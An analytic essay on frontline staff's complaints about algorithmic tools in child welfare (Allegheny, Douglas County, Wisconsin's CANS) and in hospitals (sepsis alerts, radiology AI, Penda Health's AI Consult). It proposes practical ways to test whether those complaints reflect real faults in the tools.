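### Old history outweighs the present allegation

Staff in both counties said a long record could produce a high score even when the new report was minor. An Allegheny screener described parents in custody battles who report each other so often that the score eventually gets high enough to prompt an investigation, whatever the latest allegation. A supervisor objected to high scores for 15- and 16-year-olds reported only for truancy. In Douglas County, a team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier reports and the parents' substance use were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated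 them.

Engineers can test part of this complaint by recalculating a sample of scores without any records older than, say, three years. If the truant teenagers' scores drop from 19 to 6, the old records are raising them. The original scores could still be right, since a long history can be a sign of real danger even when the latest report is minor.

The agency therefore also has to compare outcomes. Suppose that 40 percent of investigated children with a score of 19 are removed from home within two years, but only 15 percent of those whose earlier reports came almost entirely from one ex-partner. The model would be overestimating the risk in families with custody disputes, and the designers could try counting each caller only once.

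### Past decisions feed into later scores

One Allegheny screener had always heard that the tool would find families who slip through the cracks, but said the families the county kept investigating because of their scores were "tripping on every single crack". Each investigation adds to a family's record, which can raise its next score. The model predicts whether children will be removed, and the same screener pointed out that only the agency can remove them, so its involvement makes that outcome more likely.

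Police software that predicts where crime will happen raises a similar problem. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), participants from several backgrounds accepted the use of such predictions to plan where officers go, but objected to software that learns mainly from arrests and aims at more enforcement. Sending more officers to a neighbourhood will probably lead to more arrests there, which will raise the next prediction even if crime hasn't risen. Participants were discussing a fear rather than reporting a failure from their own work, so their comments are a reason to look for the problem but don't prove that it occurs.

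A police force can compare the tool's predictions with emergency calls from the public, which depend less on where officers patrol. A child-welfare agency can compare risk scores with injuries treated in hospital. The Allegheny tool's designers found more of these injuries after high-risk referrals, which is good evidence that the scores reflect more than the agency's own actions. Past investigations could still push some families' scores too high.

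### A fact that staff know is missing

An Allegheny screener recalled a high score that seemed to come mainly from a father listed on the referral. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no data on the visit, and staff sent the referral for investigation.

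Douglas County caseworkers justified four screen-outs by saying that the families already had a social worker or the parents had already been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor. They thought another score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child never stayed with overnight, while the new report was about a step-parent.

The CANS questionnaire used in Wisconsin leaves out facts about timing and cause. It covers a child's behaviour over the past 30 days. A consultant described a child who becomes severely depressed every holiday season, when one of the foster parents has to leave work to provide full-time care. The questionnaire has no place for a predictable crisis, so staff change the answers beforehand. A therapist said that children often behave worse when they begin to deal with trauma in therapy, so a worsening score can be a sign of progress.

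The caseworkers hadn't thought of the therapist's point, so an interviewer who spoke only to them would have missed it. Saxena and Guha mentioned it to a supervisor, who added that severe trauma doesn't always show in a child's behaviour. The supervisor's answer was useful, but because it was prompted, it doesn't count as an independent report of the same problem.

How to check depends on whether any database contains the missing fact. A jail has a record of the father's sentence, so an engineer can take him off the referral and recalculate the score. No database is likely to record a visiting relative. In that case, the agency could have people read the notes on a random sample of low-scoring referrals and mark those that mention a new adult in the home. If children in these homes later suffer more injuries than other children with the same scores, the missing fact matters, and designers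 could add a question about it to the referral form.

### The predicted outcome is not what the decision is about

The designers of Allegheny's tool made it predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years, to complement the screeners' focus on immediate danger. Some staff rejected basing screening decisions on long-term risk. Others were willing to consider it but didn't know how. If a child seems safe today but has a score of 18, a screener needs to know what an investigator could usefully do about the risk over the next two years.

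To see how much this matters, the county could take a random sample of the high-scoring referrals it investigated, count how many involved immediate danger, and look at what investigators did for the other families. The long-term score was useful if investigators usually arranged help for those families, but the screeners' objection has some merit if they usually closed the case after one visit.

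The mismatch in Wisconsin is worse because CANS determines foster parents' pay. A child who does well in a good foster home has fewer needs at the next assessment, so the state pays the foster parents less. A supervisor said some dedicated foster parents get half as much as others who make no effort. Another said foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child demanded the same for the next, and pressed case managers to score the child's needs higher. Caseworkers sometimes exaggerate needs too, because the basic rate is low and they fear losing a good home. As a result, some children go to therapy they don't need.

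The agency's data specialists showed the researchers cases in which the payments kept rising, which supports the complaint, though some children do get worse. Comparing children placed one after another in the same home would be a better check. If foster parents are negotiating a standard rate, the payments will stay close to $1,500 even when the children's medical and school records differ greatly. A clinician who doesn't know the payment could also reassess a random sample of the children.

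Unemployment services can make a similar mistake. In *Prediction versus discretion*, Fredriksson and Rambjer analyse a Swedish tool that predicts jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment and recommends support for those at highest risk. A caseworker may prefer to give places on a programme to those who would benefit most. Suppose a programme lowers one jobseeker's risk from 80 to 78 percent and another's from 50 to 35 percent. The tool would recommend the first, although the programme would help the second far more. Even a perfectly accurate risk score wouldn't solve this. The agency would need to estimate the programme's effect at each level of risk, ideally by assigning some places at random.

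*Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (2025) concludes from earlier research on homeless services and unemployment support that designers of these tools tend to treat a caseworker's job as accepting some people and denying others. But caseworkers also argue for their clients and match them with services. An interviewer can ask staff what they were trying to achieve in a case before asking whether the score helped.

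### The recommendation cannot be carried out

CANS may recommend a residential centre for a child with severe needs when the centres have no room. Staff then change the answers until the recommendation matches a group home or foster home that has a place, even if that home is poorly equipped to look after the child. Four in five participants said they had to follow the recommended level of care, although children often did better with relatives. The relatives' homes had to meet licensing rules first, and some families couldn't afford the repairs.

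*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) makes the same point about public services in general. An accurate prediction doesn't produce a good foster home or an affordable flat. A caseworker who has to house a child tonight can't use a CANS recommendation when no suitable place is available, though the tool's designers could reply, perhaps rightly, that it was correct about what the child needed and that the state should pay for more places.

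The workaround also hides the shortage. If staff lower a child's scores to fit the available bed, the state's records show a child with moderate needs in a suitable home, and an official who plans from those records will build too few residential places. The agency can measure the shortage by comparing each day's original recommendations with that day's vacancies. It needs separate fields for the recommended and actual placements so that staff don't have to alter the assessment.

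### Staff cannot tell what drives the score

One Allegheny screener asked the interviewer what data went into the score. Staff remembered training on how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall anyone explaining which factors affected it or by how much. A supervisor had seen a score change from 14 to 7 although the referral seemed unchanged. Experiences like this led some staff to consider the tool unreliable.

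An engineer could investigate that change by running one saved referral ten times and comparing the inputs. If identical inputs give different scores, the software has malfunctioned. If an input has changed, perhaps because another department updated its records between runs, the tool may be working as designed. The screener still needs to see what changed.

Allegheny publishes detailed documents about the model but gave its staff little information, because the designers feared staff would alter inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented anyway, for example by running the tool with and without a relative included. One worker who thought allegations raised the score avoided going "super crazy" when choosing which ones to enter.

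Staff in Wisconsin can see how the CANS answers affect the result, and they change the answers, which seems to support the designers' fear that openness leads to manipulation. But those changes determine how much foster parents earn and where children live. An Allegheny screener has much less to gain from a different score, so the same openness would probably cause less manipulation there.

Being able to see how a tool works doesn't guarantee that staff will trust it either. The Wisconsin staff could see every item in CANS but distrusted it because it left out what they considered most important. They preferred 7ei, a tool their own agency had built. A team meets to score seven aspects of a child's recovery from trauma, and supervisors follow how the scores change, but the tool doesn't predict an outcome. The agency had also spent heavily on training and expert support, so it's hard to tell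 how much of the staff's preference was due to the tool.

### Mid-range scores that staff ignore

Staff in both counties found scores in the middle of the scale useless. One Douglas County team couldn't decide whether to investigate a referral, then saw a score of 8, which seemed to them to favor neither choice. A caseworker on another referral called a 12 "a very neutral number". Allegheny staff had the same trouble with scores from about 10 to 14 and generally disregarded them.

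An 8 in Douglas County meant less than a 5 percent chance of removal, which is fairly clearly a low risk, but the team seems to have read it as a position on a scale from safe to dangerous, with the middle meaning "don't know". The predicted percentages were on the same screen, but caseworkers discussed only the score.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, observed the same habit in a field experiment with another child-protection tool. Workers appear to have talked only about the score from 1 to 20, although the screen displayed the percentage chance of removal in a corner. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent.

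Another possible explanation, from Eiermann and colleagues, is that the predicted risks differed only moderately in the middle of the scale. A change from 4 to 6 percent wouldn't settle a difficult case even for someone who understood it. An interviewer can find out which explanation applies by asking staff how many of 100 children with a score of 12 they expect to leave home. If they answer 60, the display is misleading them. If they answer correctly and still ignore the score, they may have better evidence.

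### Mistaken theories of the model

Staff who aren't given a proper explanation of the tool work out their own. In both counties, they made a game of guessing the score before they opened it. Many of their theories about what raised or lowered the score were right, but some were wrong or out of date.

| What some staff believed | County | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Many earlier referrals raise the score | Allegheny | They do raise it |
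| Younger victims get higher scores | Allegheny | Largely true |
| The allegation makes no difference | Allegheny | Broad types of allegation have counted since 2018 |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | Allegheny | The model stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| More people on the referral raise the score | Allegheny | True for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children has a negative weight |
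| Parents' criminal records raise the score | Douglas | The model didn't use them |

One Allegheny screener believed that allegations did not affect the tool's score. With researchers present, the screener reran the tool with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse for a family previously reported for truancy, and saw the score rise.

The score can rise when a screener adds a child, even though the weight for children is negative. The weight describes the effect of one more child if everything else stays the same, but a real child has an age and a history, and may be another victim, all of which can also affect the score. A screener could therefore correctly report that the score rose but be mistaken about why.

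Douglas County's caseworkers mistakenly thought that the model used parents' criminal records. The mistake was understandable, because they reviewed parents' court records and child-welfare histories together and called both "priors", but the model used only the child-welfare histories. One caseworker discussed a child who had been hurt in a fight with her mother, in a family with several criminal priors. The caseworker guessed that the score would have been 1 without those priors, because the model ignored the injury. The model did ignore the injury, but it also ignored the criminal record.

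This mistake could be dangerous. Suppose a father has a recent conviction for violence and the score is 4. A team that thinks the model has already counted the conviction may find the 4 reassuring, when it should add the conviction to its own assessment of the risk.

Caseworkers also attributed high scores to parents' drinking. In one case, the report alleged that the parents abused alcohol but said they had been sober for two weeks. The team thought the score was too high "probably because of the alcohol". The model didn't use the content of the current report, so this allegation couldn't have raised the score, though older records might have.

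Agencies can test staff theories about how a tool scores families by showing staff pairs of referrals that differ in one detail, such as a father's conviction, and asking which would score higher. Engineers then run both referrals through the model. Wrong answers that many staff share show what the training should cover. Some theories can also be used to test the model. In two Douglas County discussions, participants agreed that the tool should give a high score if a child in the family had died, and one caseworker said there was a problem with the tool if it didn't. An engineer could check this in an afternoon by looking up those families' scores.

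### The organisation presses staff to agree

Allegheny's analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the tool's high-risk default. Nobody had told staff what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had exceeded it in certain months. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes went along with the score against their own judgement. One didn't want to be accused of "not using the tool".

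Overriding the default also took more work than accepting it, because staff had to write a justification, and they doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When they got replies, some read them as explanations of why the score had been right. Some stopped sending feedback. They also said that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to and discussed its faults with colleagues less often. An analyst who saw overrides and complaints fall over the years could easily conclude that the tool had improved.

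Caseworkers who investigate families complained to a supervisor about unnecessary cases, and the supervisor screened out a referral despite its score of 13, partly to spare them. One screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool. The county could check this estimate by using its log to count the investigations that would have resulted.

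One team in Douglas County worried that, "because of the score", a supervisor might reverse its decision to screen out a referral. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied software that profiles jobseekers in Poland and concluded that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affect how frontline staff oversee such a tool. Asking staff only whether they trust the software will miss most of this.

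Staff don't always notice the pressure, or don't admit to it. One Allegheny screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. But while a researcher was watching, the same screener switched from screening out a referral to screening it in after seeing the score, although it wasn't high enough to trigger the default. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it."

An agency could ask screeners to enter a provisional recommendation before opening the score, then count how often they change it and in which direction. It could also compare override rates in the weeks before and after each monthly meeting. If overrides repeatedly fall after meetings while the mix of referrals stays the same, staff are probably responding to the meetings.

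### Errors that staff share with the tool

In the Douglas County recordings, Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. One referral alleged physical abuse but lacked important details, and the team had decided to screen it out. After they saw a score of 16, a caseworker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. The other referral alleged sexual abuse, and the team had screened it out because the child already had an open case. When they saw that the score was 20, they alerted colleagues on that case and proposed combining the referral with it.

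The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to screen in referrals with higher scores. They found no significant association in a logistic regression (β = −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), where each extra point multiplied the odds of a screen-in by about 0.98. For a ten-point difference, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds, so the tool could have had a moderate influence that the test missed. Eiermann and colleagues note that in the larger randomised trial, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases.

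The researchers never saw caseworkers criticise a score that matched their own decision. Teams said the score made sense and went on to the next referral, and they looked for faults in the model only when they disagreed with it. In Allegheny, some staff used the score to settle cases they were unsure about, and a supervisor said a high score could turn "something iffy" into a definite investigation. If such a score is wrong, nobody is likely to complain about it.

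Staff complaints over-represent cases where staff openly disagreed with the tool. If a hotline's tool produced 400 scores and 40 were misleading, staff might notice 25 of those and be misled by the other 15. They might also object to 35 sound scores. An interviewer who asked about wrong scores could then hear of 60 cases, of which 25 were real failures, and would never hear of the 15 misleading scores that nobody corrected.

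Some of these shared errors are predictable, because staff and the model use some of the same records. The few referrals that Douglas County's teams settled in under five minutes involved families with no earlier contact with the child welfare system, and such families also tend to get low scores. Caseworkers repeatedly doubted what young children said, and the model doesn't use the caller's account. If a four-year-old from a family with no record describes being hit, the team may doubt the child, see a low score of 2, and all agree to close the referral.

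The agency could find such cases by asking local hospitals which children they treated for suspected abuse within six months of a closed referral. It could then take the cases with low scores back to the team, with the outcome removed from the file.

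## What clinicians say goes wrong

Doctors and nurses have many of the same complaints as child-welfare staff, especially about facts the software lacks. They also object to the number of alerts, their timing and the work they cause. A call screener usually gets one score for each referral, but hospital software can recalculate a patient's risk throughout a stay and send an alert whenever that risk crosses a threshold.

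### Why most alerts can be false when a tool works

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and many hospitals use software to catch it early. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 patients, 2 percent of whom have sepsis. It raises an alert for 80 percent of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90 percent of those without it (its specificity).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
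|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts (about 14 percent) are true. The tool wrongly flags one in ten patients without sepsis, but there are 49 times as many of them as patients with sepsis. A nurse who gets ten alerts in a week has about a 22 percent chance of seeing no true ones (0.86¹⁰).

Staff will therefore dismiss most alerts even if the tool works exactly as designed. A high dismissal rate doesn't show that the software is broken or that the nurses are careless. Someone has to look at the patients to learn which dismissals were appropriate.

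Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the tool will then miss more patients. If sensitivity fell to 60 percent and specificity rose to 97 percent, about 29 percent of alerts would be true, and the tool would miss 80 patients with sepsis instead of 40.

Repeated false alarms make the share of true alerts even lower. If each of the 980 patients with a false alarm in the table set off three alerts, and each of the 160 with a true one set off one, only 5 percent of alerts would be true. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem from interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses at an American community hospital in 2018 and 2019. The hospital had replaced a simple rule-based sepsis alert with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning. One physician recalled that the old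 alert called for another blood test every time someone opened the patient's chart, even after a doctor had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

Everyone Henry and colleagues interviewed preferred TREWS. In later data from five hospitals, it had a sensitivity of 82 percent, and 38 percent of the alerts that staff evaluated were confirmed as sepsis. So clinicians can accept a tool even when most of its alerts are wrong. Two of the researchers had helped develop TREWS, though, which may have made participants politer about it.

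Staff who complain about false alarms may object mainly to having to respond to them. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. That would be a much lower rate than in the example above, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that care teams make the decisions and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools.

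If each check takes five minutes, staff in the example spend about 36 minutes on checks for every true case they find. That may be well worth it on a ward with enough nurses. An interviewer should ask what happened after the last few alerts and how long it took, because a hospital may need more staff or a different policy more than a new threshold.

### Alerts that come too late, or too early to check

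A correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already started treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes this problem with a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. The commentary gives the model's reported performance as 87 percent. This fell to 63 percent when evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

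The commentary presents the 87 percent as the share of cases in which the model identified high-risk patients, but also says the model missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The three figures are more likely to be AUCs, in which case 53 percent is barely better than guessing. The commentary concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion. If a doctor's orders raise the score, the alert will reach her after she has worked out the problem.

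Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. According to the commentary, this was due as much to workload and alert fatigue (the habit of ignoring alerts after seeing too many) as to the model's faults.

Nurses at UC Davis Health in California had a similar complaint about BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that nurses detected problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. Managers had suggested that it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, but Beebe pointed out that slurred speech and difficulty waking the patient appear before the vital signs it measured change. The hospital stopped using BioButton after a pilot of about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over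 its existing monitoring.

A hospital can test this complaint by comparing the time of each true alert with the time of the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics. If 96 of the 160 true alerts in the example came after such an order, only 64 of the 1,140 alerts, or under 6 percent, would have given staff a warning they didn't already have.

Clinicians want to confirm alerts by examining the patient, which is harder when an alert comes before symptoms. The TREWS developers delayed alerts until there was a sign of organ dysfunction, partly because clinicians had asked for something they could verify. Henry and colleagues think this helped staff to trust the system. When they asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some suggested evidence from clinical trials. Others said they would need to have dismissed an alert and later found that the patient had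 sepsis. A hospital could provide some of that experience by routinely telling clinicians what happened to patients whose alerts they dismissed.

Alerts may help most when the patient's condition is ambiguous. Stanford Medicine (2024) describes a tool that predicts transfers to intensive care and other signs of decline, and encourages nurses to discuss the patient with doctors. Its team reported a 10.4 percent decrease in emergencies and transfers to intensive care among 963 patients whose scores were close to the high-risk threshold. The result reflects both the score and the conversations it prompted, so it doesn't show how much the score would have achieved alone.

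### Poor photographs and changed laboratory tests

In Thailand, nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Specialists could take up to ten weeks to assess the pictures. Google developed software that could, in principle, assess them in less than ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a deep learning system. They visited regularly over eight months, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. Poor lighting produced pictures that the system couldn't grade, which frustrated the nurses. Slow internet connections delayed screening, and some patients had to come back another day. The study also raised concerns about the time and travel costs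 for patients.

An accuracy figure based on good photographs omits these problems. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients, and the software rejects 20 of the pictures and reads 90 percent of the rest correctly. Only 72 patients get a correct result, although the accuracy figure is still 90 percent. Rejecting a dark picture is probably safer than guessing, so the software may be working as designed. The clinic can check whether lighting is the cause by taking a second picture with the blinds closed and by comparing rejection rates between rooms.

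Google was studying its own product, which is normally a reason for caution. But these findings were unflattering, and the nurses complained about things any visitor to the clinics could see.

Clinicians can't see every fault in the data. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) cites a hospital that changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, while it was introducing a system to warn staff when patients were getting worse. The test results no longer matched the scale the model was designed to use. A nurse might notice only that some scores looked odd, so anyone investigating a sudden rise in complaints should also interview the laboratory manager, who would know when the test changed.

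### Results that clinicians cannot question

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied what radiologists do when a software result conflicts with their own judgment and comes without the reasons they could ask a colleague for. From January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing three departments of a large American teaching hospital. The study covered 40 radiologists and more than 1,000 diagnoses, and included 33 interviews, 21 of which were informal conversations during work or short breaks.

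In each department, radiologists reached their own diagnosis before opening the software's result. The software's result differed from their diagnosis in most of the cases the researchers observed.

| Department | What radiologists could examine again | What the software showed | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Detailed CT scans, often with earlier scans | A circle around a possible lung nodule | They examined the spot closely and regularly changed their diagnosis |
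| Breast | Mammograms, earlier images and patient records | Shapes around suspicious areas | They looked briefly and dismissed the mark |
| Children's | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images | The child's bone age in years and months | They looked at the same images again and rarely changed their answer |

Chest radiologists used what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". They zoomed in on the marked area, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked for the same spot on older scans. When the software marked three places that one radiologist hadn't flagged, he checked each one, accepted two and rejected the third.

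Breast radiologists each read images from over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each case. They had learned to expect the software to mark harmless tissue, and they considered it an extra chore. The children's radiologists were more enthusiastic about their tool at first, but it gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, while their book had one image for each year. They couldn't work out which bones the software relied on or how it reached such a precise answer.

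Radiologists in all three departments complained that they didn't know the reason for a result, so interviews about that complaint alone would have missed the difference between departments. Watching them work showed that one group had a practical way to check the result. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time pressure, the detail in the images and the tool's ability to reduce uncertainty all affect whether people make the effort to check, but they can't separate these causes with only three departments.

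The researchers also couldn't say who was right when a clinician and the software disagreed. In one case, a breast radiologist asked a patient to return for more images because of a spot the software hadn't marked. A colleague then judged the spot harmless, agreeing with the software, but the researchers had no long-term record of the patient's health to check this against.

The TREWS clinicians, however, didn't think that understanding the model's calculations would change their decisions. The screen marked the most important measurements with a star, but few clinicians had time to explore such features. They could examine the patient, as the chest radiologists could examine the scan. This suggests that designers should ask clinicians what they need in order to check a result, which may not be an explanation of how the model works.

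Explanations don't necessarily save time. *Unlocking the black box*, an interview study of 28 clinicians in Norway and Egypt that used hypothetical scenarios, found that explanations led them to question the software's output more. This questioning may improve their decisions, but a breast radiologist with three minutes per case would struggle to fit it in.

Clinicians may also fail to notice how a tool affects them. *Does AI Crowd Out Context*, a working paper on radiology, finds that radiologists engaged less with a patient's clinical history when they could see an AI prediction, and that their assessments stayed closer to the prediction. Some of this is reasonable, because a better reading of the image leaves less for the history to add. But the drop in the history's value was about 2.6 times what the paper's model of rational behaviour could justify. A radiologist who overlooks a note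 about an earlier operation may have no complaint about the software, so an interviewer should also ask what she read before deciding.

### The work of making a tool usable

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch to estimate which emergency patients were likely to develop sepsis. Rapid-response nurses, who go to patients whose condition is worsening, monitored the scores and passed warnings to doctors. *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 study by Elish and Watkins, followed the system's introduction for two years.

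The software disrupted the usual hierarchy because nurses now had to raise a possible diagnosis with doctors, based on a score that neither could explain. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says doctors sometimes asked why the software had picked out a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious.

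Nurses adapted by drawing on what they knew of the emergency team's schedules and choosing their words carefully. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the nurses had to mend established ways of working that the software had broken. They argue that hospitals often overlook such work and undervalue the people who do it.

Sarro needed an explanation more than the TREWS clinicians did because she had to persuade someone else. A hospital that tested Sepsis Watch only for accuracy would miss the difficulty of persuading others. It might also credit the software with results that depended on experienced nurses, and not understand why the same software did badly at a hospital without them. An interviewer can ask a nurse to describe everything she does between seeing an alert and getting the doctor's decision, including calls she delays until a better moment.

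Claims about saved time need the same scrutiny. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a heart procedure. The unit's director says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. But Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, testified to the city council that nurses still had to check its work. As a hypothetical example, if Sofiya made 1,000 calls and a nurse spent six minutes checking each one, the checks would take 100 hours, about half the time saved. The hospital could easily find the real figures.

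*When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) argues that hospitals should treat clinical decision support mainly as a problem of organisational design, since it changes who does what and can add to burnout. This fits what happened at Duke, but it shouldn't become an excuse for bad software. Reorganising nurses' duties would not have made BioButton's vague alerts specific.

### A list of eleven mismatches

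Reinmund and colleagues set out to give researchers a common vocabulary for such problems. They drew on their own fieldwork at an English programme to prevent falls among older people, on 22 earlier studies of tools in use, and on five workshops with 15 health and social-welfare practitioners. They listed 11 "sociotechnical challenges", meaning mismatches between how a tool functions and how people do their work.

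| Stage of care | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Gathering data | Inconsistent data; poor physical conditions; restrictions on data |
| Interpreting the output | Relevant facts missing from the model; a prediction that doesn't match the decision; output that doesn't reach the person deciding |
| Starting an action | Too little information about causes; conflicts over values |
| Several stages | Disrupted workflows; limited understanding of the tool; additional labour |

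The list can help an interviewer notice subjects she has missed. For example, in one of the earlier studies, software prepared patients' medical histories for clinicians, but overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. Doctors who never received a history would have had little to say about its accuracy. In the falls programme, staff tried to use the factors behind a risk score to choose services for a person, but they couldn't change many of those factors, such as age.

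The list is less reliable as a complete set of codes for interviews. It has no category for false alarms or for pressure to obey the tool, so a researcher would have to force them into "additional labour" or "conflicts over values". This may be partly because Reinmund and colleagues conducted their 53 fieldwork interviews with data scientists, project managers, consultants and service administrators, although practitioners took part in the workshops.

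### Pressure to follow an alert

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys might not cope with the fluid, which could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor overheard them and ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

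Hart gave this account to Scientific American. The hospital wouldn't comment on the case, but said that AI supports its care teams' judgement and doesn't supersede it. The doctor's decision suggests that Hart was right about the fluids, but it doesn't show that the alert was wrong, since the woman may well have had sepsis. The failure may have been in a protocol that turned the sepsis warning into a treatment order without accounting for her other condition, and retraining the sepsis model might not fix that.

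An interviewer should therefore ask who receives an alert, what the protocol requires them to do and who can stop the process. Nurses who fear the consequences of overriding a tool may comply without objecting, and their hospital's records will then show only that they followed the protocol.

Several clinicians who used TREWS also worried about pressure from outside the hospital. They feared that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even when a doctor disagreed, which could lead to unnecessary treatment, though this had not happened to them. Beebe described milder pressure at UC Davis, where she felt managers saw nurses who asked questions about BioButton as resistant to technology.

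### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. In 2025 Penda tested AI Consult, which uses a large language model to review a clinician's notes during a visit. Unlike a sepsis score, AI Consult can comment on almost any part of the visit and suggest, in ordinary sentences, what to do.

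*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, although the two groups it compares add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. Whenever one of them finished an important part of the record, the tool checked it and returned a colour. Green meant no concern, and yellow offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened a warning that she had to acknowledge, though she could still keep her original decision.

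OpenAI, which developed GPT-4o, the model behind the tool, funded the study. Its employees co-wrote the paper, helped with the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who judged the quality of care. Those physicians didn't know which visits had involved the tool, which is a good safeguard, but a study by people with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

Warnings alone changed little at first. Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. For clinicians without access, the software ran unseen, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. Both groups started at 35 to 40 percent. The rate doesn't distinguish between clinicians who missed the warning, closed it without reading it, or considered it and disagreed.

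Penda followed clinicians at work and found that the software had become slow when many people used it at once, so warnings came too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Clinicians' feedback also led Penda to stop the software from asking for tests that the clinics didn't have.

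Penda also told each clinician her left-in-red rate and how it compared with her colleagues'. After the repairs, coaching and comparisons, the rate fell to 20 percent for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent for those without it. During this later period, physicians found 12.7 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool than in the group without it. The difference in the first month was 4.3 percent, which could have been due to chance. Because Penda changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the comparisons contributed.

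Korom and colleagues describe the ranking as positive encouragement, but it also gave clinicians a reason to clear warnings they disagreed with. Some warnings deserved attention, since physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where a red treatment warning remained, compared with 34 percent of those that ended in green. But for warnings about diagnostic tests, the error rates were 29 percent for red and 31 percent for green. A clinician could have raised her ranking by ordering another test just to clear the warning, without improving the patient's care.

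Clinicians could also clear some warnings by writing more in their notes. Notes grew longer in the group with access to the tool, and the physicians who judged the care worked from those notes, so some of the measured improvement may reflect better record-keeping. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About 3.8 percent of those seen with the tool said they weren't feeling better at follow-up, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, and chance could explain the difference. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

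In an anonymous survey of clinicians with access to the tool, all 36 who responded said it improved care, but 21 didn't respond. The comments were more mixed. One clinician got red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others wanted advice that matched Kenyan guidelines and the drugs available locally, and one complained that the software kept changing its recommended treatment. Engineers can use these comments, unlike a satisfaction score, to reproduce specific problems.

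Penda also examined 12 patient safety reports from the study period, seven from the group with access to the software and five from the group without it. In three cases in each group, it judged that following the software's warnings might have prevented or reduced harm. One of the three patients in each group died. In three other cases, the software failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. The remaining three records lacked the information needed to make a judgment. Penda found no case in which the software's advice had caused harm.

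That is reassuring about obvious disasters, but the reporting system could capture only harm that somebody noticed and reported. Staff often filed reports after harm or possible harm to a patient. An unnecessary antibiotic that caused no visible reaction would probably never appear in the reports. The published error rates imply that physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet the whole study produced only 12 safety reports.

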